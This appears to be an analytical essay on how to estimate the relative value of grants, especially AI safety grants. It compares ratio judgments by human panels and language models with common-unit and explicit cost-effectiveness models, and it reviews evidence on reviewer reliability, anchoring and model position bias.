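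The education researcher Tom Bramley concluded from simulations that published reliability figures for adaptive judging were too high. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) then examined the problem in a study of essays. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive and No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* gives the account of the software's developers, who modified their algorithm in response to the criticism.

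QURI's merge sort is adaptive too, since each answer helps determine the next pair. The damage should be smaller with ratio judgments, because a lucky item that is compared with a much better one can be judged 0.01 times as valuable, which lowers its score much more than a plain loss would. Neither of QURI's trials measured the effect. An organiser could measure it by asking about a dozen random pairs after the sort and checking whether the fitted scale predicts the new answers as well as it fits the old ones.

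### What agreement after a discussion is worth

In the grants trial, the participants' final intervals overlapped after an hour's discussion. Sempere took this as a good sign, citing the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's estimates, know that they both know them, and so on. Rational evaluators who share what they know should therefore converge.

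Evaluators can pool their knowledge through discussion. One may know that a project has closed, and another that its founder now advises a government. Their estimates after discussion can fully reflect both facts, while an average of independent estimates gives each fact only partial weight.

But Aumann's theorem only shows that rational people with shared beliefs would agree. People who agree may have deferred to the most confident person among them, so their agreement doesn't show that they were rational or that their shared estimate is true.

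Deferring to a colleague can make the result better or worse. If six evaluators have independent errors of a factor of 5, their geometric mean has a typical error of a factor of 1.9. If they all adopt the estimate of one colleague who is no better than the rest, the typical error is still a factor of 5. But if that colleague is a specialist with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, deferring beats averaging. Sempere made the same point about groups that correctly identify their most knowledgeable member. The evaluators agree perfectly in both cases, so a reader can't tell from their agreement whether they picked the right person.

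*'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested how discussion affects agreement among reviewers by giving the same pool of 25 NIH applications to four panels with 42 reviewers in total. Three reviewers in a panel scored each application from 1 (best) to 9, the panel discussed the applications with the best initial scores, and everyone then gave final scores. The table shows average agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

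| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

As members of each panel moved towards agreement, the differences between panels grew. Part of the agreement within panels came from the procedure, because members were expected to score within the range the assigned reviewers had just announced or say openly that they would score outside it.

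One application started with an average score of 3.0 in two of the panels. In one, the three reviewers were about to settle on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. All three then gave it a worse score, 5. The other panel's reviewers finished at 3. The reviewers within each panel agreed completely, so a funder who saw only one panel's result would have had no sign that the other panel had scored the application differently.

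The comparison between panels covers only twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, all from a fairly strong pool, so it is weak evidence that discussion makes panels disagree more with each other. The evidence that discussion doesn't make them agree more is stronger, because a Finnish study that Pier and colleagues describe also supports it. That study randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, gave both the same 65 applications, and found that discussion did not improve reliability.

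### Seeing other people's scores

Numbers can shift opinions even when nobody argues for them. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports field experiments in two research competitions at an American medical school, with 369 evaluators, 97 proposals and 761 reviews. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers. The evaluators could then change their own scores.

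Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points on an eight- or nine-point scale, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Nobody in the control group changed a score, though that group supplied only 38 of the reviews.

Because the scores were invented, the evaluators learned nothing about the proposals from them. They weren't necessarily irrational to adjust their estimates, since real scores from other experts would have been worth considering, and most evaluators moved only a little. But the experiment shows that estimates can converge even when evaluators share no knowledge.

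The evaluators' explanations make this harder to detect. One evaluator lowered a score from 5 to 3 after seeing an invented score of "1–3", and wrote that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a confounding factor. The flaw may well have been real, but the evaluator looked for it because of the invented score. So when evaluators give good reasons for changing a score after a discussion, those reasons may not be what caused the change.

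The stronger effect of low scores would count against proposals that divide opinion. If two evaluators score a proposal 3 and 7 and then see each other's scores, average reactions would turn these into 3.45 and 6.24, lowering the mean from 5 to about 4.85. A proposal that both scored 5 would stay at 5. The penalty is small, but it would fall on grants that one informed enthusiast might be right about. The size of the asymmetry is uncertain. In the simplest analysis, middling first scores fell by 0.63 when paired with lower scores and rose by 0.56 when paired with higher ones. When the researchers compared each evaluator's reviews with that evaluator's other reviews, the fall was 0.91 and the rise 0.51.

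The Delphi method, which Sempere had suggested after the trial on documents, is meant to reduce social pressure by showing experts only an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Lane and colleagues' experiment resembles a single Delphi round without the reasons. Its evaluators were anonymous and still moved towards the numbers they were shown, so anonymity removes the influence of status but not of other people's estimates. The experiment doesn't show whether several rounds with reasons would make estimates of grants more accurate.

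An organiser can avoid part of the problem by having evaluators exchange facts before they see any numbers. Keeping the original ratings, as Leech suggested, also matters for measuring reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that higher agreement after discussion isn't evidence of higher reliability, and that independent reviews are the best practical way to measure it.

### Why the true values stay hidden

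Grants meant to prevent a catastrophe may take decades to show results, and even a visible result doesn't show what would have happened without the grant. Sempere considered Allan Dafoe's senior strategy post at DeepMind, an AI company, a promising sign for the Oxford grant. To value the grant by that result, an evaluator would need to know whether Dafoe would have got such a post without the grant, who would have had the job instead, and what DeepMind would have done differently.

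Even in medical research, where grants produce papers and citations within a few years, evidence on how well reviewers' scores predict results is hard to interpret. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* compared the scores of funded grants with what they later produced. Rejected applications have no grant output to measure, so such a study covers only the narrow range of scores at the top. Reviewers who were excellent at spotting bad proposals could therefore still do poorly on this test.

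A strong correlation between rankings and later success could also mislead. *Does peer review choose the best science?* points out that if elite institutions produce more highly cited work, a system that ranked applicants by institution without reading the applications would also appear to work. Evaluators of AI safety grants could likewise appear accurate by favouring famous organisations, which tend to have more staff and therefore produce more. To find out whether evaluators add anything, researchers have to test whether their rankings predict success among recipients of similar size and reputation.

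### Tests that an organiser could run

The easiest test is to include hidden duplicates, where the app repeats some pairs much later in the session with the two grants in the opposite order. Suppose an evaluator first says that A is worth 10 times B, and later that B is worth 0.25 times A, which makes A worth 4 times B. The answers differ by a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to an error of about a factor of 1.9 in each if they are equally noisy. One pair shows very little, but 20 duplicates would estimate a typical error of a factor of 2.4 to within about 2.0 to 3.3. Evaluators may remember their earlier answers, so this test gives a lower limit on their noise.

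A repeat session a few weeks later would also reveal changes in how an evaluator interprets the question. Sempere proposed letting people come back another day and view both sets of answers side by side. For a fair test, they should see their old answers only after finishing the new ones, and should have learned nothing new about the grants in the meantime.

Sempere and Hesselberg et al. both suggest using a second independent panel, which is the most direct way to test a whole procedure, including its discussion. The two panels should get the same factual briefing and have no contact until both have finished. Nine grants are too few for this test. If the panels' values on the log scale correlated at 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.29 to 0.96 with nine grants, and from 0.62 to 0.90 with 30. The organiser should also count how often the two panels would have funded different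 grants, since panels can correlate highly and still disagree about grants near the funding cutoff.

Splitting one panel in half and correlating the two halves' estimates is cheaper than convening a second panel. A panel of six can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. The correlation gives the reliability of a panel of three, so the organiser has to adjust it upwards for the full panel. A correlation of 0.6 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.75 for all six. This works only with estimates made before the discussion, because afterwards both halves have heard the same arguments.

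Two panels drawn from the same circle of friends may make the same mistakes, so a useful second panel would include people who learned about AI safety outside Sempere's circle.

The organiser could find out who stretches or compresses ratios by mixing in questions with known answers, such as budgets or staff numbers, and plotting each evaluator's stated ratios against the true ones on log scales. A slope of 1 means the evaluator gets the size of the differences right on average, while a slope of 0.5 means they report roughly the square root of each ratio. But someone who is good at estimating budgets may be poor at judging what would have happened without a grant.

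Education researchers use another check that would suit grants. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes a study in which pupils' mathematics grades, but not their English grades, predicted the scores that assessors gave their mathematical work. This suggested that the assessors were judging mathematics rather than good writing. The organiser of a grant ranking could similarly test whether a recipient's fame, or an evaluator's friendship with its staff, predicts the ranking better than what the grant achieved.

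Investigating a few grants thoroughly would come closest to testing the ranking's accuracy. The organiser could pick five at random and have an investigator who hasn't seen the ranking spend a week on each, interviewing the recipients, other funders and people who used the work. The investigator's ratios would still be estimates, but they would draw on facts that nobody can collect in an hour about what would have happened without each grant. If the quick ratios differed from the investigator's by a factor of 2, a funder could use the quick method for small grants. If they differed by a factor of 50, having more evaluators answer the same questions would probably not help.

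## Can language models make the comparisons?

Human judgments are slow to collect. QURI's trial on nine grants took 20 to 40 hours, and Deep Funding needed about nine months to collect 650 comparisons. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can compare two written proposals in seconds. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $0.0046 a pair, against $54.90 for an hour-long human review. At that rate, comparing all 36 pairs of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants would cost 17 cents, and all 4,753 pairs of Deep Funding's 98 projects about $22. An organiser who can afford every pair doesn't need merge sort, which skips some pairs and so can hide circular preferences.

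### Nine models and a jury

Gasquez used language models to make the comparisons in Deep Funding's contest to weight 45 core projects. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude, made 612 comparisons, with tools to search the web and look at each project's code repository. Gasquez fitted a scale to their answers with the contest's formula and led the public leaderboard "most of the time", without using the jury's answers. Adding those answers didn't improve the score.

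That is less impressive than it sounds, because Gasquez also found that fitting weights to the published jury answers, without any AI, would have placed in the top three. The account doesn't give a final placing, and Gasquez expected the hidden jury data to change the order a lot.

The models' main advantage was that they could place projects no juror had compared, which jury answers alone can't do. Gasquez could add new projects by updating a few files and running the models again.

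### Simulated jurors

Niemerg wanted Verdict to show jurors a suggested winner and multiple for each pair, with a short explanation. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes a first attempt, in which a model imitated the ten most active jurors. The model tended to pick option A when the options were in alphabetical order. It also often gave round multiples such as 5, whatever the projects' weights implied. Checking only the winners would not reveal errors in the multiples. If the right multiples for two pairs are 1.5 and 30, answering 5 for both overstates the first more than threefold and understates the second sixfold.

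Niemerg steered the model away from both biases by starting from a set of weights that Gasquez had already produced. If those weights gave one project 6% and another 2%, the prompt would list the first as worth 3 times the second. The prompt also included an instruction to disagree with such figures in fewer than 10% of cases. Multiples taken from a single set of weights are also bound to be consistent with each other. But the model was then mostly writing reasons for an existing ranking, so a juror who accepted its suggestion was largely agreeing with Gasquez.

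The project summaries that jurors liked so much drew on the same ranking. Niemerg gave the summarising model each project's rank, along with four sample summaries for projects of different importance, to stop it from praising everything equally. Jurors were therefore exposed to the ranking through the tone of the summary as well as through the explicit suggestion.

Jurors' answers help decide which contest entries win, so showing jurors suggestions makes the process circular. Say a juror would have answered 2, sees a suggestion of 8 and settles on 4. Under the squared-error rule, an entry that also says 8 now gets a penalty of 0.48 instead of 1.92, though it is no more accurate. One entrant in the later round, who signs as David and is probably Gasquez, used a starting ranking that several AI agents had agreed on, according to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. Any entry close to the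 ranking behind Verdict's suggestions would benefit from anchoring, even if everyone acted in good faith.

Verdict could avoid most of this by hiding the suggestion until the juror has answered, then storing both the first answer and any revision. ICLR, a machine learning conference, offered reviewers a model's feedback only after they had written their first reviews. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who accepted the feedback changed their reviews. That figure doesn't show whether the changes made the reviews better or worse.

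### Weights for thousands of dependencies

For the software that the 98 projects depend on, Niemerg had models produce the first set of weights in four steps.

1. A model searched each project's code and discarded dependencies that the project used only indirectly or not at all. This cut 13,099 project–dependency pairs to 5,314, for $10 to $15.
2. It described how the project used each remaining dependency.
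3. For random pairs of dependencies, a model argued the strongest case for one, then the strongest case for the other, weighed the two, and gave a winner and a multiple.
4. Niemerg fitted a scale to the multiples with Huber loss.

The third step used about five comparisons per dependency, or roughly 26,600 in all. That is about 40 times as many as the jurors made in the trial. Arguing both sides first should discourage snap answers, but Niemerg does not report testing this.

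The prompt also suggested multiples of 2 to 5 for dependencies of similar importance and 1,000 to 10,000 for extreme cases. The spread of the final weights therefore depends partly on Niemerg's choice of ranges. An organiser could find out how much by changing "2 to 5" to "1.1 to 2" and fitting the scale again.

Several maintainers said the models had found the three to five most critical dependencies in nearly every case, though they were looking at the finished list at the time. One maintainer argued that two dependencies deserved much more weight because of planned work the model had no information about. Missing facts would be a far bigger problem with grants, because a model can search code to see how a project uses a library, but no file records whether another funder would have paid for a seminar series.

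### Order effects and circles

Position bias is the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that swapping their order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25%, 44% and 76% of cases. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a test on political science data, a swap changed fewer than 9% of verdicts.

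The direction of position bias can vary even for the same model, so an organiser can't correct for it by assuming that models favour the first option. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model picked the same position in both orders 300 times, and 273 of those picks were for the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 795 times and chose the second position in all but one.

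Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal the order bias either. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when the request was identical. The organiser has to ask in both orders and average the answers on the log scale. If a model rates A at 4 times B when A comes first and 9 times B when A comes second, the geometric mean is 6. Averaging cancels the bias exactly if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Even without averaging, the scales from the two orders in *JEV versus LLMs* correlated at 0.982, because small biases largely cancel over many pairs.

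Circular preferences are harder to remove. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's preferences were circular in 4.7% of sets of three answers, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Choosing at random would make 25% of sets circular. Nine grants contain 84 sets of three, so at these rates about 4 to 13 of them would be circular. The number could be higher for a shortlist of good proposals, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that circular preferences generally became more common as the candidates got closer in quality.

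Random error explains only some of the inconsistencies in a model's comparisons. If a model followed a single ranking with random errors, and picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it would pick A over C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that seven open models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the order and wording held fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

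Chawla and colleagues explain many of these circles as a mixture of several consistent rankings. A committee can likewise prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's ranking is consistent. For grants, a model might sometimes rank by total value and sometimes by counterfactual value. If so, repeating the comparisons would estimate the mixture more precisely but wouldn't make it consistent. Conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also broke the rule when comparing the populations of cities.

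### QURI's own use of models

*Opinion Fuzzing*, a QURI proposal, addresses this instability by asking many models the same question in different wordings and from different simulated perspectives, then reporting the spread of answers. The spread would show an organiser how much the answer depends on the model, wording and perspective, but it would not reveal errors that the models share.

Adding more models helps less when the models share errors. If nine models each have a typical error of a factor of 5 and their errors are independent, their geometric mean has a typical error of a factor of 1.7. If half the error variance is common to all nine, the typical error is a factor of 3.3, and adding more models with the same shared error can't bring it below 3.1. Models seem likely to share some errors. When Sandström and Thelwall had several models score 142 Swedish fellowship proposals, the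 models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other and at only 0.22 with the experts' average.

Having one model play several reviewers may not help much. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested a council of five personas, all played by the same model, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. The council found no more flaws in proposals than a single review by that model. Reviewing each proposal section by section worked better.

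QURI also has a tool, Squiggle AI, that turns a question into a cost-effectiveness model for 10 to 35 cents. In one example, the model estimated that $1 billion for the Against Malaria Foundation would produce 8 million years of healthy life and that restoring Notre-Dame would produce 9,000, a ratio of about 900. The core calculation is 12 lines long, so a reader can at least inspect its assumptions.

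Foresight Institute describes LongtermWiki as Gooen's main current project and also lists his 2026 project on using language models to evaluate documents about longtermist strategy and priorities (longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future). Gooen generates the wiki entirely with language models and has warned that a percentage or grade without a citation may be a guess by Claude. Readers can check the wiki's grant dates and amounts against the funders' records, but an uncited estimate of relative value on the wiki is another model judgment and shouldn't count as independent support for QURI's method.

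### How model reviews compare with human ones

The largest test covers 2,267 applications to two British research councils. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) averaged ten scores per application from Gemma 3 27B, the best of six models, and correlated the resulting ranking with people's scores.

| | Outside reviewers | Panel members |
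|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| The model and one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model comes close to matching an outside reviewer, but that is a low standard because outside reviewers agree little with each other. If the correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers reflects an opinion they share, one reviewer's scores correlate with that opinion at about 0.49, and the model's at about 0.38. Panel members agreed more with each other, perhaps partly because they had all read the outside reviews first, which the model had not. Given two applications, the model picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time.

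These figures probably understate what models can do. The applications had to stay on a secure system, so the researchers used small models that could run there, and the comparisons used only two sections of each application. But more text doesn't always help. For the Swedish proposals, the same model's correlation with the experts was 0.33 when it was given titles and summaries and 0.24 when it was given full texts, although 142 proposals are too few to be sure of the difference.

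Pairwise comparison has produced closer agreement. Ding and colleagues had a model compare every pair of proposals for experiments at a neutron source in Tennessee. Its rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the round. (The researchers broke ties in each ranking by using the other, which raises the correlation a little.)

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a similar tournament of over a thousand match-ups, which cost about $200 instead of $3,000. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the models did as well as generalist reviewers at identifying the applications the funder later chose. The test favoured the reviewers, because an application they left off the shortlist had little chance of being funded.

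All these studies tested whether models rank proposals in a similar order to people. Only Deep Funding tested multiples, and its jurors' own multiples were very noisy. A funder could reasonably use a model to sort applications before it trusts a model's estimate that one grant is worth 8 times another. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses models to sort. It sends the proposals that models score lowest to two experts for a quick look, and rejects a proposal without full review only if both experts also find it weak.

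### Predicting the panel or valuing the grant

Deep Funding rewards contestants for predicting the jury's judgments, so a model can score well and still be wrong about the projects. If jurors overrate famous projects threefold relative to lesser-known ones, a model that reproduces this error gets a penalty of zero, while a model that gives the true ratio gets a penalty of 1.21 for each pair of a famous and a lesser-known project.

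Correlations with reviewers have the same limitation, since a model that saw something the reviewers had missed would score lower for it. Ding and colleagues instead tested rankings against the papers that accepted proposals produced. They scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the productive proposals, from 1 for the top to 0 for the bottom. For one instrument, the model's ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474. A random order would score about 0.5, so neither ranking showed any ability to pick out the productive proposals, though Ding and colleagues conclude that the model was no worse than people. Both might have done better if rejected proposals could have produced papers too.

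Thorne and colleagues tested a model without needing a human verdict. They planted flaws in six real proposals, such as an inflated budget or an impossible timetable, and checked whether the model's review mentioned them. The model readily detected when a proposal didn't fit the funding call, but largely missed problems with clarity.

The same approach would work for relative values. An organiser could take the description of a past grant, add that another funder had already offered the full amount, and ask the model for its ratios again. The grant's counterfactual value should drop sharply. If it doesn't, the model is probably judging the project instead of the grant. Someone would still have to find out whether a real grant had another willing funder, usually by asking the people involved.

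## When is a common unit or an explicit model better?

The two main alternatives to ratio judgments are to value every grant in one unit, such as percentage points of existential risk, and to model the steps by which each grant leads to its effects. These approaches overlap, since most models express their results in some unit and QURI's later work on ratios also uses models.

### What a single unit can hide

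Gooen made the case for ratios in 2023 with an example about money. Suppose an evaluator thinks giving an average person $1 is worth 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life. The range is wide because incomes vary and nobody knows how much health a dollar buys. By the same reasoning, $5 is worth 0.005 to 500 minutes.

Someone who sees only these two ranges can't tell that $5 is better than $1. If they treat the ranges as independent, $5 is worth anything from 0.0015 to 17,000 times as much as $1, and there is about a 37% chance that $1 is worth more. The evaluator never doubted that $5 is worth slightly less than five times as much as $1, since each extra dollar matters a little less. Almost all the uncertainty is about converting money into minutes, and it affects both amounts equally.

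Grants in the same field share sources of uncertainty. The values of two AI safety research grants both depend on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether research can prevent it. An evaluator might be uncertain by a factor of 1,000 about how many percentage points each grant took off existential risk, but still be confident that one grant achieved 2 to 4 times as much as the other.

### Relative value functions

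Gooen's solution is a relative value function, which is code that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. QURI writes these functions in Squiggle, which can store an uncertain quantity as a list of random draws. Each position in the list stands for one way the world might be. In the money example, the code draws a value for $1 in each of these possible worlds and multiplies it by a number between 4.7 and 5 to get the value of $5 in the same world.

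| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $1, in minutes | 0.01 | 0.3 | 20 |
| $5 as a multiple of $1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Value of $5, in minutes | 0.049 | 1.44 | 100 |

Dividing the two values within each world gives back 4.9, 4.8 and 5.0. Treating the ranges as independent means also dividing values from different worlds, which can give results as low as 0.002 or as high as 10,000.

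Gooen's sample code adds two more items, a 0.001% and a 0.005% chance of death. It links these risks to the money through one very uncertain estimate, that the 0.001% risk is as bad as losing $10 to $10,000. The function can then compare any two of the four items. It gives a narrow range when comparing $5 with $1 or one risk with the other, and a wide range when comparing money with a risk.

Gooen also argues that people can build separate lists and join them later if the lists overlap. Suppose one evaluator knows research and judges that a research grant is worth 2 to 4 times as much as a fellowship. Another knows policy and judges that a seminar series is worth 0.1 to 0.3 times as much as the same fellowship. If their errors are independent, the research grant is worth about 16 times as much as the seminars, with a 90% interval of roughly 9 to 31. But if the evaluators mean different things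 by the fellowship's value, joining the lists introduces an error that can't be seen in either list.

His claim that ratios stay the same when the unit changes needs a similar qualification. If a funder comes to believe that the future could be ten times as large as it had thought, every grant that lowers the risk of extinction becomes ten times as valuable, and their ratios to one another don't change. A malaria grant gains much less value, so its ratio to the others does change. Ratios are therefore most stable between grants that do good in the same way.

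### Is a table of ratios more than a list of values?

Readers of Gooen's proposal questioned whether a table of ratios added anything to a list of values in one unit. If the table is consistent, any one of its columns is such a list, and dividing one value in it by another gives every other ratio in the table.

Gooen agreed that the table is a way to present one underlying set of values, provided that the set keeps the correlations between items. But he replied that lists in a single unit almost never keep them. People publish a separate range for each item, so the reader can't tell which uncertainties the items share.

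That is a good argument for storing correlations, but they can be stored with a common unit too. Gooen's code sets the value of $1 to 1, expresses the values of the other three items in dollars, and divides one value by another when someone asks for a ratio. This works because the code keeps all the draws. A list of estimates in percentage points of existential risk would work equally well if its author published the draws too.

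The argument also doesn't support the way QURI questioned its evaluators. An evaluator who gives one range for A's value relative to B's and another for B's relative to C's hasn't said whether the two uncertainties are related. To find out, the organiser would have to ask what the uncertainties depend on, and the evaluator would have to start building a model to answer.

### Modelling the Oxford grant

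Sempere tried an explicit model on the Oxford grant, which paid for research at GovAI and which most evaluators in his trial put first. GovAI had published an account of how its work was supposed to make AI safer, and he turned part of it into a chain of estimates:

- There is a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, before 2030.
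- If so, there is a 30% chance that it happens in Britain.
- If so, there is a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it.
- In that case, GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

The first three estimates multiply to a 3.24% chance that GovAI's 5 percentage points matter, so its overall effect is 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reported 0.081, half as much, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. This was a mistake, since the 5 points are already the difference between the two probabilities.

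He then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1% to 30% for AGI by 2030, 10% to 50% for Britain, 80% to 100% for DeepMind, and a gain of 0.1 to 10 points from GovAI's work. He reported a result of 0.52 percentage points, but these ranges give an average of only about 0.05, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.0006 to 0.2.

Readers can find and correct both errors because Sempere published his inputs. If he had only said that the Oxford grant was worth 30 times as much as the Stanford grant, readers couldn't have checked his reasoning. The model also shows which inputs to research next. On the log scale, about 60% of the variance comes from the size of GovAI's effect and a third from the chance of AGI by 2030, so further research on where DeepMind has its offices would barely reduce the uncertainty.

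Neither error changes Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. He used Linch Zhang's estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. Even at the low end, a reduction of 0.05 points would be worth about $500 million, more than 1,000 times the $429,770 grant. But the model's estimate covers all of GovAI's work, and the grant paid for only part of it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that GovAI would have done 95% as much good without the money. The grant itself would then be worth about $25 million, or 58 times its cost, which is still excellent. A real evaluation would need to estimate that percentage.

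Eli Lifland thought the model was too optimistic. He also objected that it leaves out field-building, which he believed was GovAI's main route to impact. People GovAI trains or persuades may work anywhere, so their influence doesn't depend on DeepMind building AGI in Britain. If field-building improved the odds by 0.1 points in the other 97% of cases, it would add nearly 0.1 points to the total, about twice the average from Sempere's ranges.

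An evaluator comparing two grants could include field-building in a single ratio without modeling it, but nobody else would know whether they had included it. Lifland could raise his objection only because Sempere had written down the steps.

### One unit for every kind of grant

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, goes further than Sempere and puts numbers on nearly everything. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) explains that this works especially well for comparing grants with different aims, such as better government policy and more technical research. A later essay in the series defines a unit for these comparisons.

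On the scale, 0 is the value of a future in which the Sun explodes today, and 100 is the expected value of the future as things stand. Moving from 100 to 101 is a 1% improvement of the future, and a grant scores 1 if it improves the future at a rate of 1% per $5 billion. The $5 billion is arbitrary, and Stein-Perlman chose it so that many decent opportunities would score between 1 and 20.

One example values extra money for AI safety nonprofits, using numbers that are partly placeholders:

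1. There is a 40% chance that AI systems take control from humanity, which would make the future worthless. Lowering this by one percentage point raises the chance of a good future from 60% to 61%, a relative improvement of 1.67%.
2. A year of work by all the nonprofits lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.8 points, which is worth about 1.3%. It also improves futures without a takeover by 0.6%, for a total of about 2%.
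3. The nonprofits spend $1 billion a year. Another $10 million would increase their funding by 1% but their value by only 0.1%, because the best projects already have money.
4. The extra $10 million therefore improves the future by 0.002%, which is 1% per $5 billion, a score of 1.

The nonprofits' average score is 10, since $1 billion buys a 2% improvement. A funder who compared this average with the value of an extra dollar elsewhere would overrate the nonprofits tenfold. Simple ratio judgments have the same problem, but the third step of this calculation shows the difference between average and marginal value.

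The conversion rates matter just as much. If the chance of a takeover were 80% instead of 40%, lowering it by one percentage point would improve the future by 5% instead of 1.67%. Grants that reduce this risk would become three times as valuable relative to grants that improve the future in other ways, but their values relative to each other would stay the same.

### How large a lead is convincing?

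Stein-Perlman also gives a rule for judging whether one grant is better than another when its estimate is higher. Suppose each estimate is the product of four independent numbers, and each number has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. The product then has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3^√4, or about 1.7, and the ratio of two such products has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.7^√2, or about 2.1. If one grant looks 2.1 times as good as another, the funder can be 75% confident that it is better, because only half of the errors larger than that factor would reverse the order.

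An error factor of 1.3 is very optimistic for AI safety. Two estimates as uncertain as Sempere's range-based model of GovAI would need to differ by a factor of about 5.6 to give the same confidence.

The required lead shrinks if the two estimates share some of their inputs. If three of the four numbers are the same for both grants, they cancel in the ratio, so a 1.45-fold lead is enough for 75% confidence and a 2.1-fold lead gives 91%. Stein-Perlman therefore advises making the narrowest comparison possible. If two grants both aim to improve government policy, an evaluator can compare how much each improves it without estimating what better policy is worth. Gooen makes the same argument for ratios, though Stein-Perlman prefers a common unit.

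Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, uses the same idea for climate grants, as Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) explain. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, from Founders Pledge, describes moving from uncertainty about exact cost-effectiveness to confidence in the differences between options. Uncertainties that the options share have to be considered jointly, while independent uncertainties multiply.

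One reader of this research pointed out that relying on ratios can mislead when two grants do little good in most circumstances and much more in a few.

| | 90% chance | 10% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Grant B | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |

In one example, grant B is worth twice as much as grant A nine times out of ten, so the median ratio favours B. But A's expected value is 3.9 times B's, because A is worth more in the remaining case, where the stakes are highest. A distribution of ratios doesn't show how large the values are in each case. A funder needs those values to compare the grants' expected values, and a relative value function can supply them only if it stores them as well as the ratios.

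### Cost, openness and the kinds of grant

The table compares the approaches as a funder would meet them, with ratio judgments meaning direct answers from evaluators.

| | Ratio judgments | Common unit | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About a minute per answer, plus briefing and discussion | Low once conversion rates exist | Highest, mainly for research on the inputs |
| Openness to challenge | Poor without written reasons | Depends on whether the conversion rates are public | Best, if the inputs are public |
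| Similar grants | Good | Poor if shared uncertainties are lost | Good if the models share inputs |
| Dissimilar grants | Possible, but evaluators may differ a hundredfold | Good if the conversion rates are credible | Good if the models end in the same unit |
| Harmful grants | Poor | Negative values work | Negative values work, and the harmful step is visible |
| Whether to fund at all | Needs a benchmark | Yes | Yes, if the result has a unit |

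Using ratios instead of explicit models saves less time than it seems to. QURI's trial took several hours per grant in total, while Gooen (2025), in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, reports that AI has cut the time he needs to build a model from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. These times aren't fully comparable, because the trial collected six people's opinions and a quick model has one author. Gooen also warns that the AI tends to be overconfident. Still, writing the code is no longer a strong reason to avoid models, and most of the work is now finding good inputs. Relative value functions also had poor software support when QURI launched its site for sharing Squiggle models. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* described the feature for them as "partially broken and undocumented".

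A common unit can be as opaque as a ratio. Stein-Perlman relies on private estimates of what various goals are worth and can't publish them, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the numbers that matter most. The essay on grantmaking also warns that most people's rough calculations are much worse than their intuition. This is a serious objection to asking six evaluators to build models, since an evaluator who can sensibly say "about 5 times as good" may have no idea how to estimate the chance that DeepMind builds AGI.

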